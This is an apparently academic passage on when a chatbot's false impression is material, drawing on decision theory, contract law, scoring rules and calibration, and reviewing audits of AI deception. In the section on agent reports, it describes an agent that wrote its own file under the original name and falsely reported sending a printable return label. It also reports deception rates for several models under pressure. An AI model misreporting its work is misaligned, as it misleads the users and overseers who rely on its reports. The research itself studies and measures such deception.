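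A claim can be material because of later decisions even if it had no effect on the purchase. The buyer who keeps the laptop plugged in buys it with or without the lie. Months later, before a trip, they consider packing a spare power supply, which is 10 worth of trouble but prevents a loss of 60 if the battery is worn. They should pack it if their belief that the battery is good is at the informed level of 0.5, but the lie has raised that belief to 0.9, so they leave the supply at home and are worse off by an expected 20. A false belief stops causing such losses once experience corrects it, so those the user rarely gets to check deserve more weight.

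Whitmeyer shows that information becomes more valuable when the same decision recurs, even if the user discounts the future. Repetition multiplies every payoff by a constant, which increases the loss from a false impression but doesn't change the point at which the user would switch options. A cut-off based on whether the choice changes therefore gives the same result for one laptop as for twelve, while a cut-off based on the size of the loss may not.

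All of this assumes that nobody else reacts to what the user knows. van Rooy describes a game in which two people guess the colour of a card in turn. Each wins 1 euro if they agree, but if they disagree, the one who is right wins 3. The first player guesses at random and the second picks the other colour, so each wins 1.50 on average. If someone openly tells the first player the colour, the second copies the first player's guess and both get 1. Truthful information can leave a person worse off when others see them receive it, so a materiality test for a negotiation would have to model how the other side would react.

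### Asking the user

The most direct way to get these inputs is to ask the user, which is called *preference elicitation*. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers a system that must choose for a user whose values are unknown. The system starts with a probability distribution over the user's possible values and revises it after each answer. In a typical question, called a *standard gamble*, the user chooses between getting a particular outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with a stated probability and the worst outcome otherwise.

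In the laptop case, the certain outcome is walking away, the best outcome is a laptop with a new battery, and the worst is a laptop with a worn one. The buyer's switching point is the probability of a new battery at which they are indifferent between buying and walking away. If a claim raises the buyer's estimate of that probability from 50% to 90%, the chatbot only has to ask whether they would buy at each of those two probabilities. If they would buy at 90% but not at 50%, the claim changes their choice.

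Questions take time and effort, which Boutilier weighs against their benefit. An earlier method always selected the single question with the highest value of information. That method fails when only a combination of answers can change the decision. In an invented example, recommending a laptop is worth 20 to a buyer, unless they both travel often and work away from power sockets, in which case it is worth −15. Each condition holds for half of buyers, independently. After one "yes", recommending the laptop is still worth 2.5 on average, so neither question has any value by itself and the system asks neither. Asking both would spare a quarter of buyers a loss of 15, an average benefit of 3.75 per buyer. Boutilier instead plans the whole interview in advance, treating the user's values as the hidden state and choosing at each step whether to ask another question or decide.

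Asking still depends on people knowing their own values, which Boutilier says they find very difficult to assess. The model allows for wrong answers at a fixed rate. If that rate were 10%, a buyer with a switching point of 0.6 would answer both of the chatbot's questions correctly 81% of the time. Real mistakes are probably more common near the switching point, where the buyer has little preference between the options.

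The interview can also change what it measures. A chatbot that asks how bad a worn battery would be tells the buyer that the battery might be worn. The answers may also be incomplete, because buyers can't mention a rental they have never heard of and have good reason not to tell a seller how much they want something.

### Inferring values from behaviour

A developer could instead infer what people value from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone does not determine what a person values. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward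 function.

The same buyer could therefore be a perfectly rational person who wants what they choose, someone who wants the opposite and gets every choice wrong, or someone who wants nothing and acts from habit. More data wouldn't show which description is correct, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description favors the silly ones instead of ruling them out, because they are among the simplest. A realistic account has to specify a person's biases as well as their values, so it is longer. Any realistic account also has a counterpart, with the values and the planner both reversed, that is about equally simple.

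Even the sign of a decision loss can depend on which description of the buyer is right. Suppose a buyer correctly puts the chance of a new battery at 0.7 and refuses the laptop. Perhaps they travel for work and a worn battery would cost them 400, so they are right to refuse. Or perhaps it would cost them 150 and they are too nervous to make a purchase that is good for them. The chatbot then exaggerates, which raises the buyer's belief to 0.9, and they buy the laptop. In expectation, the traveller loses 50 and the nervous buyer gains 25, although both refused before the claim and bought after it.

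This problem affects only the loss. Predicting a changed choice requires no view about which choices are mistakes, and the theorem assumes perfect prediction. So a test that stops at the choice, as the FTC's does, needs only data on behaviour. A test that measures harm, like the AI Act's, also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which no observation can supply. They point out that people often agree on when someone else is irrational, so many such assumptions must be widely shared. Few people would dispute that a buyer prefers a working battery, but auditors are likely to disagree much more about whether it is irrational to refuse a medicine because of a rare side effect.

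### The reasonable person as a fixed profile

Courts avoid much of this work by considering a reasonable person instead of the actual listener. In the decision model, this means assigning everyone the same options, values, beliefs and trust. This standard is easy to apply and requires no personal data, but it clears claims that harm unusual users. For example, a reasonable buyer with a switching point of 0.6 buys at both 0.7 and 0.9, so the exaggeration that left the traveller 50 worse off would count as immaterial.

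Under the American Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a misrepresentation is material if it would be likely to induce a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows that it would be likely to induce this particular recipient to agree (§162(2), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Avoidance of Contract / Defects in the Bargaining Process*). Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Materiality* (2016) gives the example of a seller who mistakenly says that a house built in 1923 dates from 1922. The error is immaterial unless the seller knows that the buyer has a special reason, such as a sentimental one, for wanting a house from 1922.

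Because the two halves of the rule are alternatives, knowledge about the listener can only add to what is material. A shop that knows the traveller works on trains can't hide behind the reasonable buyer. Nor can a shop clear a lie about the battery by pointing out that this customer keeps the laptop plugged in, if the lie would have swayed a reasonable buyer. (The customer may still fail to show that they relied on it.)

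The Restatement of Torts, which the FTC cites, is broader. Its §538(2), which vLex's *Materiality of the Representation* quotes, also covers a speaker who only *has reason to know* what the particular recipient is likely to consider important. This wording suits chatbots better. If a buyer mentioned the trains twenty messages before asking about the battery, people could argue about whether the chatbot "knew" this when it answered, but it certainly had reason to know.

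A court can use the fixed profile to decide materiality and then look at the actual listener separately. *Lester A. Barrer, Appellant, v. Women's National Bank* (Judge Edwards, 1985) concerned a man who had two days to buy back his house after a tax sale. A bank lent Barrer $17,400, then stopped the cheque when it learned, among other things, that he was six months behind on his mortgage. Barrer recalled saying that he *thought* he was two months behind. The appeals court sent the case back for trial. One question was whether any single misstatement was likely to induce a reasonable bank to lend and, if none was, whether they were material together. Another was whether this bank had relied on them. It had lent the money without a credit check that took only minutes, and its president felt sorry for Barrer, so it may not have cared much about the details of his finances.

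Developers could divide the work the same way, screening answers with a standard user profile and studying the individual user only when the screening or the conversation gives them a reason to.

Sometimes nobody can work out what the listener would have done without the lie. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), a law article on deceit, explains that English courts then presume a material lie influenced the listener, unless the liar proves that the listener learned the truth and went ahead anyway, or said that they didn't care. One justification is that someone who lies to obtain a particular decision usually knows the listener fairly well, so the attempt is evidence that the lie worked. That evidence is weaker for a chatbot, which may have produced the falsehood by accident.

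### Knowledge that also helps a manipulator

Anyone who knows the point at which a buyer would switch from refusing to accepting also knows how much exaggeration it takes to make the sale, and may not even have to lie. In an example from van Rooy, a listener can refuse an offer and get 0, or accept and gain 3 in one of three equally likely states and lose 2 in the other two. Accepting is worth −1/3 on average, so the listener refuses. If the actual state is one of the bad ones, a speaker who wants the listener to accept truthfully rules out the other bad state. The listener now sees an even chance of the good state, expects to gain 0.5, accepts and loses 2.

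The half-truth works because the speaker knows that even odds are enough for this listener. It would fail if a bad outcome meant a loss of 4 instead of 2. It would also fail if the listener knew the speaker's strategy, because the speaker gives a partial answer only when the state is bad.

Collecting such knowledge also reduces users' privacy. *A Wrong Turn* distinguishes three expenses of informing someone: learning more about the subject, communicating it better, and learning more about the recipient. It argues that speakers who fear liability for misleading people are likely to spend more on the second and third, not the first. A rule that made materiality depend on each user's circumstances could therefore encourage shops to build detailed profiles of their customers in the name of protecting them.

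The best reply is that a speaker can be honest without any of this knowledge. A chatbot doesn't need to know anything about the buyer to say that half of the batch got new batteries. Only someone deciding which errors matter most needs to know the buyer's switching point, and that can be an auditor who reads the conversation later and can't influence the sale. The auditor can start from the standard profile and add only what the buyer volunteered. §162 doesn't require more, since it covers what the speaker already knows and imposes no duty to investigate.

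Reading users' conversations still intrudes on their privacy, though less than profiling them does. And the reply doesn't work for a chatbot that applies the test itself before answering. Such a chatbot would have the buyer's profile while in a position to exploit it, and its estimate of a lie's effect might be self-serving (a later section examines this problem). This is a good reason to keep the materiality test out of the system that talks to the user.

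### False beliefs that change no choice

People can also object to a lie that doesn't change what they do. *A Wrong Turn* adapts a real dispute in which Susan tried to escape a prenuptial agreement with Louis. In its version, Louis's only deception is to give her an engagement ring with a fake diamond. If she would have married him and signed the agreement anyway, the lie causes no decision loss in a model limited to choices. Susan has still been wronged if, for example, Louis meant to mislead her about the strength of his affection.

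Contract law partly recognises such complaints. Under §164(1) of the Restatement, someone can cancel a contract if they were induced to agree by a misrepresentation that was either fraudulent or material, and they justifiably relied on it. A deliberate lie therefore doesn't have to be material, but it must have induced the agreement, so someone whose decision the lie didn't affect can't cancel under this rule. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the less material a falsehood is, the less likely the victim is to have relied on it.

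The decision model can include these complaints if accurate belief has a value of its own. One way is to subtract a penalty from the user's payoff equal to *w* times the squared distance between their belief and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the battery is new and 0 if it is worn. If the informed belief is *p* and the false impression is *q*, the expected cost of the inaccuracy works out at *w*(*p* − *q*)², and

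total loss = decision loss + *w*(*p* − *q*)².

A buyer whose belief rises from 0.61 to 1.0 buys the laptop either way, so they have no decision loss. When *w* is 20, however, the exaggeration causes them a loss of about 3.

With this repair, every false impression causes some loss, so only the cut-off separates material impressions from immaterial ones. The analyst also needs a separate *w* for each fact. It might be large for the diamond, close to zero for the year the shop opened, and even negative for the person who would rather hear a false compliment once they have arrived at the bar. A developer could estimate *w* by asking users what they would give to know a fact after every related choice is over. Even then, their answers may partly reflect later choices that they expect to face but can't yet name, which the next section discusses.

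A separate rule against all false statements avoids assigning a value to accuracy, but it doesn't help a developer rank breaches by seriousness. Suppose someone asks a companion chatbot whether any human reads their messages, gets a false answer, and would have kept writing the same things if told the truth. This lie would come last if the developer ranked breaches by decision loss alone.

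## Judging a false belief when the user's decision is unknown

Someone who asks a chatbot how likely a refurbished laptop is to have a new battery might be buying one, selling one or settling an argument. If the chatbot can't ask which, an analyst can't calculate the decision loss from a wrong answer in the usual way, because the user's options and their values are unknown. But the analyst may still know the informed belief *p* and the false impression *q*, which are enough to calculate an average loss and a worst-case loss.

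### Average and worst-case losses

For every choice between acting and not acting on a single yes-or-no fact, we can set the value of not acting at 0 and scale the payoffs so that acting is worth 1 − *t* if the fact holds and −*t* if it doesn't. The expected value of acting is then *p* − *t*, so *t* is the switching point. The laptop purchase has this form, with *t* equal to 0.6. Multiplying by 250, the difference between its payoffs of +100 and −150, restores the original values. We call this multiplier the *payoff span*.

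A false impression changes the choice only if *t* lies between *p* and *q*, and the decision loss is then |*p* − *t*|. (This is a lemma in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009).) Suppose that switching points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a user's switching point falls between the two beliefs is |*q* − *p*|. Among the users it affects, the loss rises steadily from 0 for those with switching points next to *p* to |*q* − *p*| for those next to *q*, so it averages half of |*q* − *p*|. The average loss over all users is the product of these two figures:

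average loss = (*q* − *p*)²/2.

The worst case is a user whose switching point is just short of *q*, so that the false impression is only just enough to change their choice. Their loss approaches |*q* − *p*|.

When a belief moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the average loss is 0.08 and the worst-case loss is 0.4. Multiplying these by the laptop's payoff span of 250 gives 20 and 100. The actual laptop buyer, whose switching point is 0.6, loses 25.

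For any two different beliefs, some decision has a switching point between them, so a developer who asks whether a false impression *could* change somebody's choice will always find that it could. Considering the worst case becomes useful when the rule ignores small losses. If it ignores losses below 5 and no user has a payoff span above 250, any shift in belief smaller than 0.02 is immaterial, whatever the users are deciding.

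These results extend to choices with more than two actions, because each switching point adds its own loss. With the right of return, for example, the switching points at 0.2 and about 0.87 have payoff spans of 100 and 150. Moving the user's belief from 0.5 to 0.9 crosses only the second, so the loss is 150 times the distance from 0.5 to that point, or 55, as before.

### Scoring rules as mixtures of decisions

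Forecasters have long used squared error to judge predictions. A *scoring rule* assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The quadratic score, also called the Brier score, is proper and equals the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0. Someone who states *q* when the correct probability is *p* can expect an extra penalty of (*q* − *p*)², exactly twice the average decision loss above.

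The plain distance from the truth isn't a proper penalty, though it may seem just as natural. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) illustrates this with a draw from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue ball. Someone who gives each colour its correct probability of one third gets a total penalty of 4/3, whichever ball comes out. Someone who absurdly gives every colour a probability of 0 gets a total of only 1.

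The link between the quadratic score and decisions is one case of a general result. Extending work from the 1960s, Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, showed that essentially every proper scoring rule is a mixture of two-action decisions. Let *m*(*t*) be the weight on decisions with switching point *t*. The penalty for stating a probability *x* is then

- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t* if the fact holds;
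- ∫₀ˣ *t* *m*(*t*) d*t* if it doesn't.

The first integral adds up what a person with belief *x* misses by not acting in decisions whose switching points are above *x*, and the second adds up what they lose by acting in decisions whose switching points are below *x*. In Levinstein's account, the weight *m*(*t*) is the chance of facing a decision with switching point *t*, multiplied by the stakes the person expects in it. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much each decision counts.

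| Weight on switching points | Scoring rule | A decision it roughly suits |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Quadratic | A bet at a price picked at random |
| Heavy near 0 and 1 | Logarithmic | Insuring a house against fire |
| Heavy near 0.5 | Spherical | Carrying an umbrella |

The choice of weights can change which of two errors ranks as worse. Suppose one chatbot answer raises a user's belief that a battery is new from 0.5 to 0.6, and another lowers their estimate of a drug's serious side effect from 1% to 0.01%. With even weights, the average loss from the battery answer is about 100 times as large. With logarithmic weights, which are 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), the drug answer has the larger average loss, 0.036 compared with 0.020. An auditor who sorted answers by squared error would rank errors about rare dangers near the bottom.

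Even weights aren't neutral, because they depend on the scale used. Spreading switching points evenly over log odds instead of probability gives the logarithmic weighting. Similarly, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper scoring rule over the others, although in practice they often rank forecasts differently. Analysts can also adopt a weighting without noticing. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the statistician David Hand showed this for the area under the ROC curve, a popular measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. For a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to averaging over an undesirable mix of costs.

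None of the standard weightings fits real decisions exactly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the logarithmic weight grows without limit near 0 and 1. It gives an infinite loss to any user whom a chatbot makes completely certain of something that is only probable. Levinstein would insure a house differently at a fire risk of 1% than at 0.01%, but would not change the insurance between risks of one in a million and one in ten million. A developer with sales records could probably do better by using them to estimate customers' switching points.

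Facts also need different weights. Levinstein notes that people are much more likely to bet on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. A speaker who knows nothing about a particular user may still know which facts people commonly act on. A causal diagram can also show that some facts deserve no weight.

The previous section's penalty for inaccuracy, *w*(*p* − *q*)², has the same form as the average loss, so its *w* could partly stand for later choices that the user can't yet name. One such choice, with a payoff span of 250 and an evenly spread switching point, gives a *w* of 125. An analyst who has already modelled those choices should leave them out of *w*, or the same loss will count twice.

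### The cost of trusting miscalibrated forecasts

Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which one forecaster serves many people whose decisions are unknown. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Expected calibration error*, the usual measure of miscalibration, is the average distance between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

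*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) shows that expected calibration error can overstate the harm. In its example, half of a forecaster's predictions put the chance of rain at 40%, and it rains on 20% of those days. The other half put it at 60%, and it rains on 80% of those days. The expected calibration error is 0.2. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choices if they knew the correct frequencies, so they lose nothing.

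Their alternative, *calibration decision loss*, is based on how much more people facing a given decision would gain on average if someone replaced each forecast with the actual frequency behind it. The loss is the largest such gain over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. If the loss is small, everyone can safely act on the forecasts as if they were correct.

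The worst-case loss in the rain example is greater than zero. Suppose the umbrella user gets a payoff of 1 for a choice that suits the weather and 0 otherwise, but could also take a taxi, which is worth 0.61 in any weather. Going by the forecasts, they expect at most 0.6 from walking, with or without the umbrella, so they always take the taxi. With the correct frequencies, they would walk and get 0.8 on average, so the forecasts lower their average payoff by 0.19 a day.

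Hu and Wu prove that

(expected calibration error)² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × expected calibration error.

Two examples from Gopalan and Hu's 2025 survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show why the range is so wide. Suppose a forecaster always says 50% when the true chance is 55%. Someone who guesses "no" at 50% is right 45% of the time, instead of the 55% they would get by guessing "yes". The loss is 0.1, twice the calibration error. Now suppose every forecast is 0.05 too high, but the forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range. For any one switching point, only about one forecast in twenty is on the wrong side, and most of those errors cause little loss. No decision loses more than about 0.0026 per forecast, which is close to the square of 0.05. The square appears for the same reason as in the average loss above, except that here the forecasts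 vary instead of the switching points.

In Hu and Wu's main result, a forecaster predicts rain one day at a time while an adversary chooses the weather. A forecaster with a fixed method would fail, because the adversary could keep it dry whenever the method gives a chance of rain above 50% and make it rain otherwise. Hu and Wu's algorithm randomizes its forecasts, which keeps the expected calibration decision loss over *T* days to the order of log *T*/√*T*. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than the logarithmic factor. The rate is faster than any algorithm can guarantee for expected calibration error, so a forecaster can protect people's decisions sooner than it can make every stated probability match the observed frequency of rain.

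Checking an existing forecaster is harder. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite sample of forecasts and outcomes is enough, in general, to estimate calibration decision loss even roughly. This is because the loss compares the forecasts with the best possible correction, which may treat 61.37% and 61.38% completely differently, and an auditor may see each of those numbers only once. The problem becomes manageable if the correction must preserve the forecasts' order, so that the higher of two forecasts never ends up below the other. Requiring the correction to be smooth doesn't help. The paper also proves that Pool Adjacent Violators, a common recalibration method, does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction for every decision at once.

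Tiny errors can also cause large losses when everyone has the same switching point. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who says 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make them all 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. But someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% gets it wrong every day. Adding random noise to the forecasts stops people from acting on such small differences. If the forecasts are an average distance ε from some calibrated set, suitable noise limits the calibration decision loss to the order of √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting the forecasts one by one can guarantee a better rate.

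### Restricting the decisions that count

Protecting every possible decision becomes impractical when a forecast covers many outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions can produce an enormous number of forecasts, and an auditor would need examples of each. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by restricting the set of decisions. It calls a forecaster *decision calibrated* for a set of decisions if people who face them can correctly predict their average loss by treating the forecasts as true. Their predictions must be correct whether they follow the rule that would be best for their own decision if the forecasts were true, or a rule that would be best for another decision in the set with the same actions. It follows that none of those other rules would serve a person better than trusting the forecasts.

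This condition is stricter in one respect than having no decision loss. The umbrella user in the rain example expects to choose correctly 60% of the time but does so 80% of the time. They make the best choices but misjudge how well they will do, so the forecasts aren't decision calibrated for them.

If the set of decisions includes every possible decision, decision calibration is the same as full calibration. If it includes only decisions with at most *K* actions, the number of examples needed to test or achieve decision calibration grows at a manageable rate with *K* and the number of outcomes. To correct a forecaster, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm groups forecasts by the action they recommend, searching for the grouping with the largest average errors. It then shifts the forecasts in each group to remove those errors, and repeats the process.

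Zhao and colleagues tested recalibration on a classifier of skin lesions. In one test, a hospital chose whether to treat each patient. Its actual loss was generally much larger than the forecasts implied, but after recalibration the two nearly matched. In another test, with 500 randomly generated decisions of three actions each, about five rounds of correction were enough to shrink the gap between expected and actual losses, though the losses themselves fell only slightly. Recalibration mostly helped decision-makers predict their losses more accurately and did not change their decisions very much.

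Calibration decision loss and decision calibration both measure a stream of forecasts, not one statement. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee concerns the average patient and doesn't assure any individual of a low expected loss. A calibrated forecaster can even deceive. Suppose a shop knows that half of its laptops have a 50% chance of a new battery and the other half a 90% chance, but its chatbot gives 70% for all of them. Over many sales, 70% of the batteries are new, so the chatbot is perfectly calibrated and its calibration decision loss is zero. But if a buyer with the usual switching point of 0.6 asks about one of the worse laptops, they will buy it and lose 25 in expectation, because the chatbot withheld what the shop knew.

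These measures are therefore better for checking whether users can rely on a chatbot's probabilities overall than for judging a particular answer. Even then, an auditor would need to look at the beliefs users form as well as the numbers the chatbot states, since a buyer may take "probably new" to mean anything from 60% to 95%.

### Small effects on many people

When users' decisions are unknown, a false impression that is unlikely to change any one user's choice can still change many choices if a chatbot gives the same answer to a very large number of people. Suppose the answer moves a million users from an informed belief of 0.50 to 0.52, and their switching points are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each user then has a 2% chance of choosing differently, so about 20,000 of them would. The table compares this with a much larger false impression in a smaller group, using a payoff span of 250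 for everyone.

| | One million people, 0.50 to 0.52 | 2,500 people, 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person's choice changes | 2% | 40% |
| Choices changed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Average loss per person | 0.05 | 20 |
| Average loss per changed choice | 2.5 | 50 |
| Total loss | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If an answer counted as material only when each person's chance of switching exceeded a cut-off of, say, 5%, the second answer would be material and the first would not. A cut-off on the total number of changed choices would treat the first as 20 times worse, and one on total loss would treat them as equal. The FTC's wording, "likely to affect" a consumer's decision, doesn't settle which cut-off to use, because the first answer is unlikely to have changed any particular person's choice but practically certain to have changed somebody's.

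An advantage of a per-person cut-off is that a sentence doesn't become material just because the chatbot is popular. With a fixed cut-off on the total, a large enough audience would turn almost any rounding error into a material falsehood. The per-person test also fits a dispute between one user and one company, where conversations with other users are irrelevant.

But a developer who applies only the per-person test will miss real harm, especially when choices affect other people, as votes and vaccinations do. Halving the shift in belief cuts users' own average loss to a quarter but only halves the number of changed choices, and the harm to others probably depends on that number. For example, twenty thousand changed votes can decide an election even if hardly any of the voters would much regret their own.

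When a developer is deciding what to fix, it seems best to use loss per person for remedies that burden every user, and total loss for remedies that the developer pays for once. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, so the first answer costs each user an average of five cents. Adding a caveat that takes ten seconds to read would cost someone who values their time at $20 an hour slightly more than that. The number of users doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the cost and the benefit equally. But correcting a wrong entry in the chatbot's database costs the same for ten users as for a million, and for a million it would be worth up to $50,000.

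These totals assume that switching points are spread evenly, and that assumption matters most for small shifts. If everyone sees the same laptop at the same price, their switching points may bunch together. If all million users had a switching point of 0.51, moving their belief from 0.50 to 0.52 would change every choice, for a total loss of 2.5 million, but if they were all at 0.6, it would change none. For a small shift, the developer mainly needs to know how many users have switching points close to the informed belief.

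Small effects can also add up for one person. Someone who gets 50 such answers, each with a 2% chance of changing a different decision, will on average make one choice differently because of them. A per-person cut-off should therefore cover everything a chatbot tells that person, not each answer separately.

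## How materiality is applied in audits of chatbots and measured in experiments

An auditor who reads a chatbot's conversations rarely knows the user's switching point. Two recent audit methods therefore use another language model, called the *judge*, to assess whether a false impression was material. Other researchers run experiments and observe what people choose after talking to an AI system, but most of these experiments test persuasion in general and don't isolate the effect of a false claim.

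### Microsoft's materiality clause

In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) describe an audit pipeline that they built at Microsoft and tried out on deception. They count a chatbot as deceptive if it commits itself to something that conflicts with the materials the audit treats as true, or that goes beyond what those materials support. It can do this by asserting, implying or omitting something, and its intentions don't matter. The commitment must also be material, meaning that correcting it would "plausibly and non-trivially" affect what the user understands about the task, how far they rely on the chatbot, or what they decide.

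In the decision model, the comparison case is telling the truth, so the lie to Ana, who would have bought the laptop anyway, is material. The clause is broader than a test of changed choices because it also covers effects on understanding. A judge could therefore find an exaggeration material even if it did not affect the purchase. This puts the clause closer to *TSC* than to the FTC's test. The words "plausibly" and "non-trivially" set cut-offs without giving numbers.

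The judge reads the conversation and predicts what a correction would have done, without calculating any of this. The user in these conversations is also a language model playing a part, so there is no real decision to check the prediction against.

In the pipeline, a language model drafts a definition of the behaviour and a list of examples, which researchers edit into a scoring rubric. Another model writes scenarios and then plays the user in conversations with the chatbot under audit. The judge scores each conversation, and the pipeline reports the percentage that comply. The deception rubric has ten criteria, and a conversation that fails any of them counts as non-compliant. Six prohibit actions such as fabricating evidence, and four require actions, such as admitting uncertainty, when the situation calls for them.

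Fogliato and colleagues built their test cases by combining the six forbidden behaviours with four situations: the user relies on the answer, states a false premise, challenges a contradiction, or asks for an official answer. Five scenarios for each combination gave 120 conversations of up to six turns. With GPT-5.5 as both the chatbot and the judge, and Grok 4.3 as the user, 82% of the conversations complied.

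This figure was fairly stable when the researchers repeated the same procedure. Five more rounds of judging gave 81% to 83%, and new conversations from the same scenarios gave 82% to 87%. It was much less stable when they changed the procedure. Replacing the simulated user with GPT-5.5 raised compliance above 90%, and so did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence. Changing the judge had the largest effect, as the compliance rates for three chatbots show:

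| Judge | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

All three judges scored the same conversations, so the differences within a column come entirely from the judging. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked its own model first. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking of two products by switching judges.

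Even the two judges with similar overall results for GPT-5.5, 82% and 80%, often flagged different conversations. At least one of them flagged 36 of the 120 conversations, but both flagged only 10. That is more than the overlap of about four expected if they had flagged at random at the same rates. Still, a developer who fixed every conversation GPT-5.5 flagged would miss more than half of the conversations Opus 4.7 flagged.

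It is unclear how much of this disagreement is about materiality. Opus 4.7 more often flagged mild concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal factual errors. The judges may have disagreed about whether a mild concession would change what a user understands or does, whether it was false, or how much evidence they needed. When Fogliato and colleagues asked for a single overall verdict instead of ten separate scores, the two judges still disagreed on 20 conversations. The instructions included the materiality clause both times, so neither comparison isolates its effect. Researchers could isolate it by having the judges mark every misrepresentation, however trivial, and then separately mark the material ones.

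The rule that a conversation fails if it fails any one criterion can also lower the score. If a judge wrongly flagged each of the ten criteria 2% of the time, independently, a perfectly honest chatbot would score 82%. This probably isn't the main reason the actual score was 82%, because the score was still 84% when GPT-5.5 gave only one overall verdict.

An auditor could make the judge's reasoning easier to check by asking for the inputs instead of the conclusion. The judge would list the actions open to the user, estimate the user's belief with and without the false statement, and give a range for the switching point. A short program would then calculate the conclusion from these inputs. Judges would still disagree, but the auditor could see whether they disagreed about the user's options, beliefs or values.

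### Misleading reports by AI agents

Materiality is often easier to judge when an AI system acts for the user, because the user has already said what they want. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and other applications. It looks for reports that materially mislead the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. As in Microsoft's audit, the agent's intentions don't matter, and a failure the agent honestly reports doesn't count.

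In one task, the user asks the agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file is unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for completing the task.

A decision model handles this case easily, because the user would ask for another label if they knew the file was unreadable but does nothing if they believe the report. The definition leaves open what makes a fact material, but the answer is fairly obvious for many of these tasks. For example, if an agent says it has deleted a set of emails but has deleted none, the user will probably not delete them either.

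Zhang and colleagues built 477 test cases from 257 everyday tasks. Each case includes a pressure that might cause the agent to mislead, such as an instruction from someone in authority, a broken file or a limit on searches. Each also has a version without the pressure. A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, extracts what the agent knew, did and said at each turn, then decides whether a report was misleading. It does this three times, and at least two of the verdicts have to agree.

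Of the nine models tested under pressure, Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs among 472 with a clear verdict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 114 among 459, or 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 15%. GPT-6 Astra's was only 1.7%, but the judge reached no clear verdict on about 15% of its runs. If all of those were deceptive, its rate would be about 17%, so its low rate is less certain than that of Claude Opus 5, which had only five unclear runs. For most models, the majority of deceptive runs involved an explicit false claim rather than an omission or evasive wording. These rates apply to agents under pressure and don't measure how often the same agents mislead users about ordinary tasks.

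The two audits treat corrections differently. Zhang and colleagues don't count an agent as deceptive if it corrects a false claim by the end of the task, but under Microsoft's rubric, a later correction doesn't undo an earlier misrepresentation. Which rule is better depends on when the user acts. Someone who reads only the final report loses nothing from an error the agent has already corrected, but someone chatting about a laptop might buy it after a false claim in the third turn and before the correction in the fifth.

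### What people chose after talking to AI systems

Both audits depend on a judge's guess about the user, and even experts can guess wrong about how a conversation will affect people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30 that included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then made a choice with real incentives. The chatbot flattered them and mostly offered arguments for what they already favoured. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% predicted that this would push people further in the direction they were leaning, but the conversations pulled people's choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The experiment tested advice, not lies, but its result is a reason to be cautious about any rubric that relies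 on imagined effects.

Several other experiments have tested AI systems designed to steer people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or one of two manipulative ones, all based on GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after the conversation, and the researchers inferred their choices from the ratings.

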